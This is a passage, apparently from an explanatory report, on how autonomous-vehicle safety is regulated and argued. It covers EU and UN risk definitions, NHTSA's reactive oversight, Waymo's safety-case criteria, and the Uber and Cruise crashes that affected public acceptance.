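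Current rules mostly require an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) examines the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles. Both treat safety as "the absence of unreasonable risk" and use human driving as the baseline. Neither definition requires mathematical proof. The EU version ties the acceptable risk to the roads and conditions the maker designed the system for, which makes sense because an average over all roads would be a poor standard for a city taxi.

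The US federal system that produced Waymo's data acts mainly after problems occur. Companies report crashes, and NHTSA investigates patterns and oversees recalls. This system caught the school-bus problem with help from local schools that could record it. But it depends on somebody noticing a fault, so one that appears only on quiet roads at night could last much longer.

Before it releases a new version, Waymo relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria Waymo applies before it updates safety-relevant software, enters a new city or introduces a new vehicle. Senior Waymo committees then decide whether the remaining risk is within the company's targets. Waymo acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to make this decision.

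A safety case can combine all the kinds of evidence discussed so far. A proof might cover following distances, simulation might cover rare emergencies, and road statistics might later confirm the predictions. The weakness of a safety case is that the company that wants to deploy the car also chooses the criteria and judges whether it has met them. Publishing the criteria helps, but an outsider would need to see the evidence behind each one to know how demanding they are.

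A good average safety record does not guarantee public acceptance either. Teoh and colleagues cite two driverless programmes that each shut down after one notorious crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from General Motors' Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Regulators who use human driving as the baseline have to decide whether that means the same number of injuries or the same conduct towards other people. The EU regulation gives accident statistics as an example of an acceptance criterion, and the 2025 review finds it unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond them. For example, accident statistics would not count a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone.
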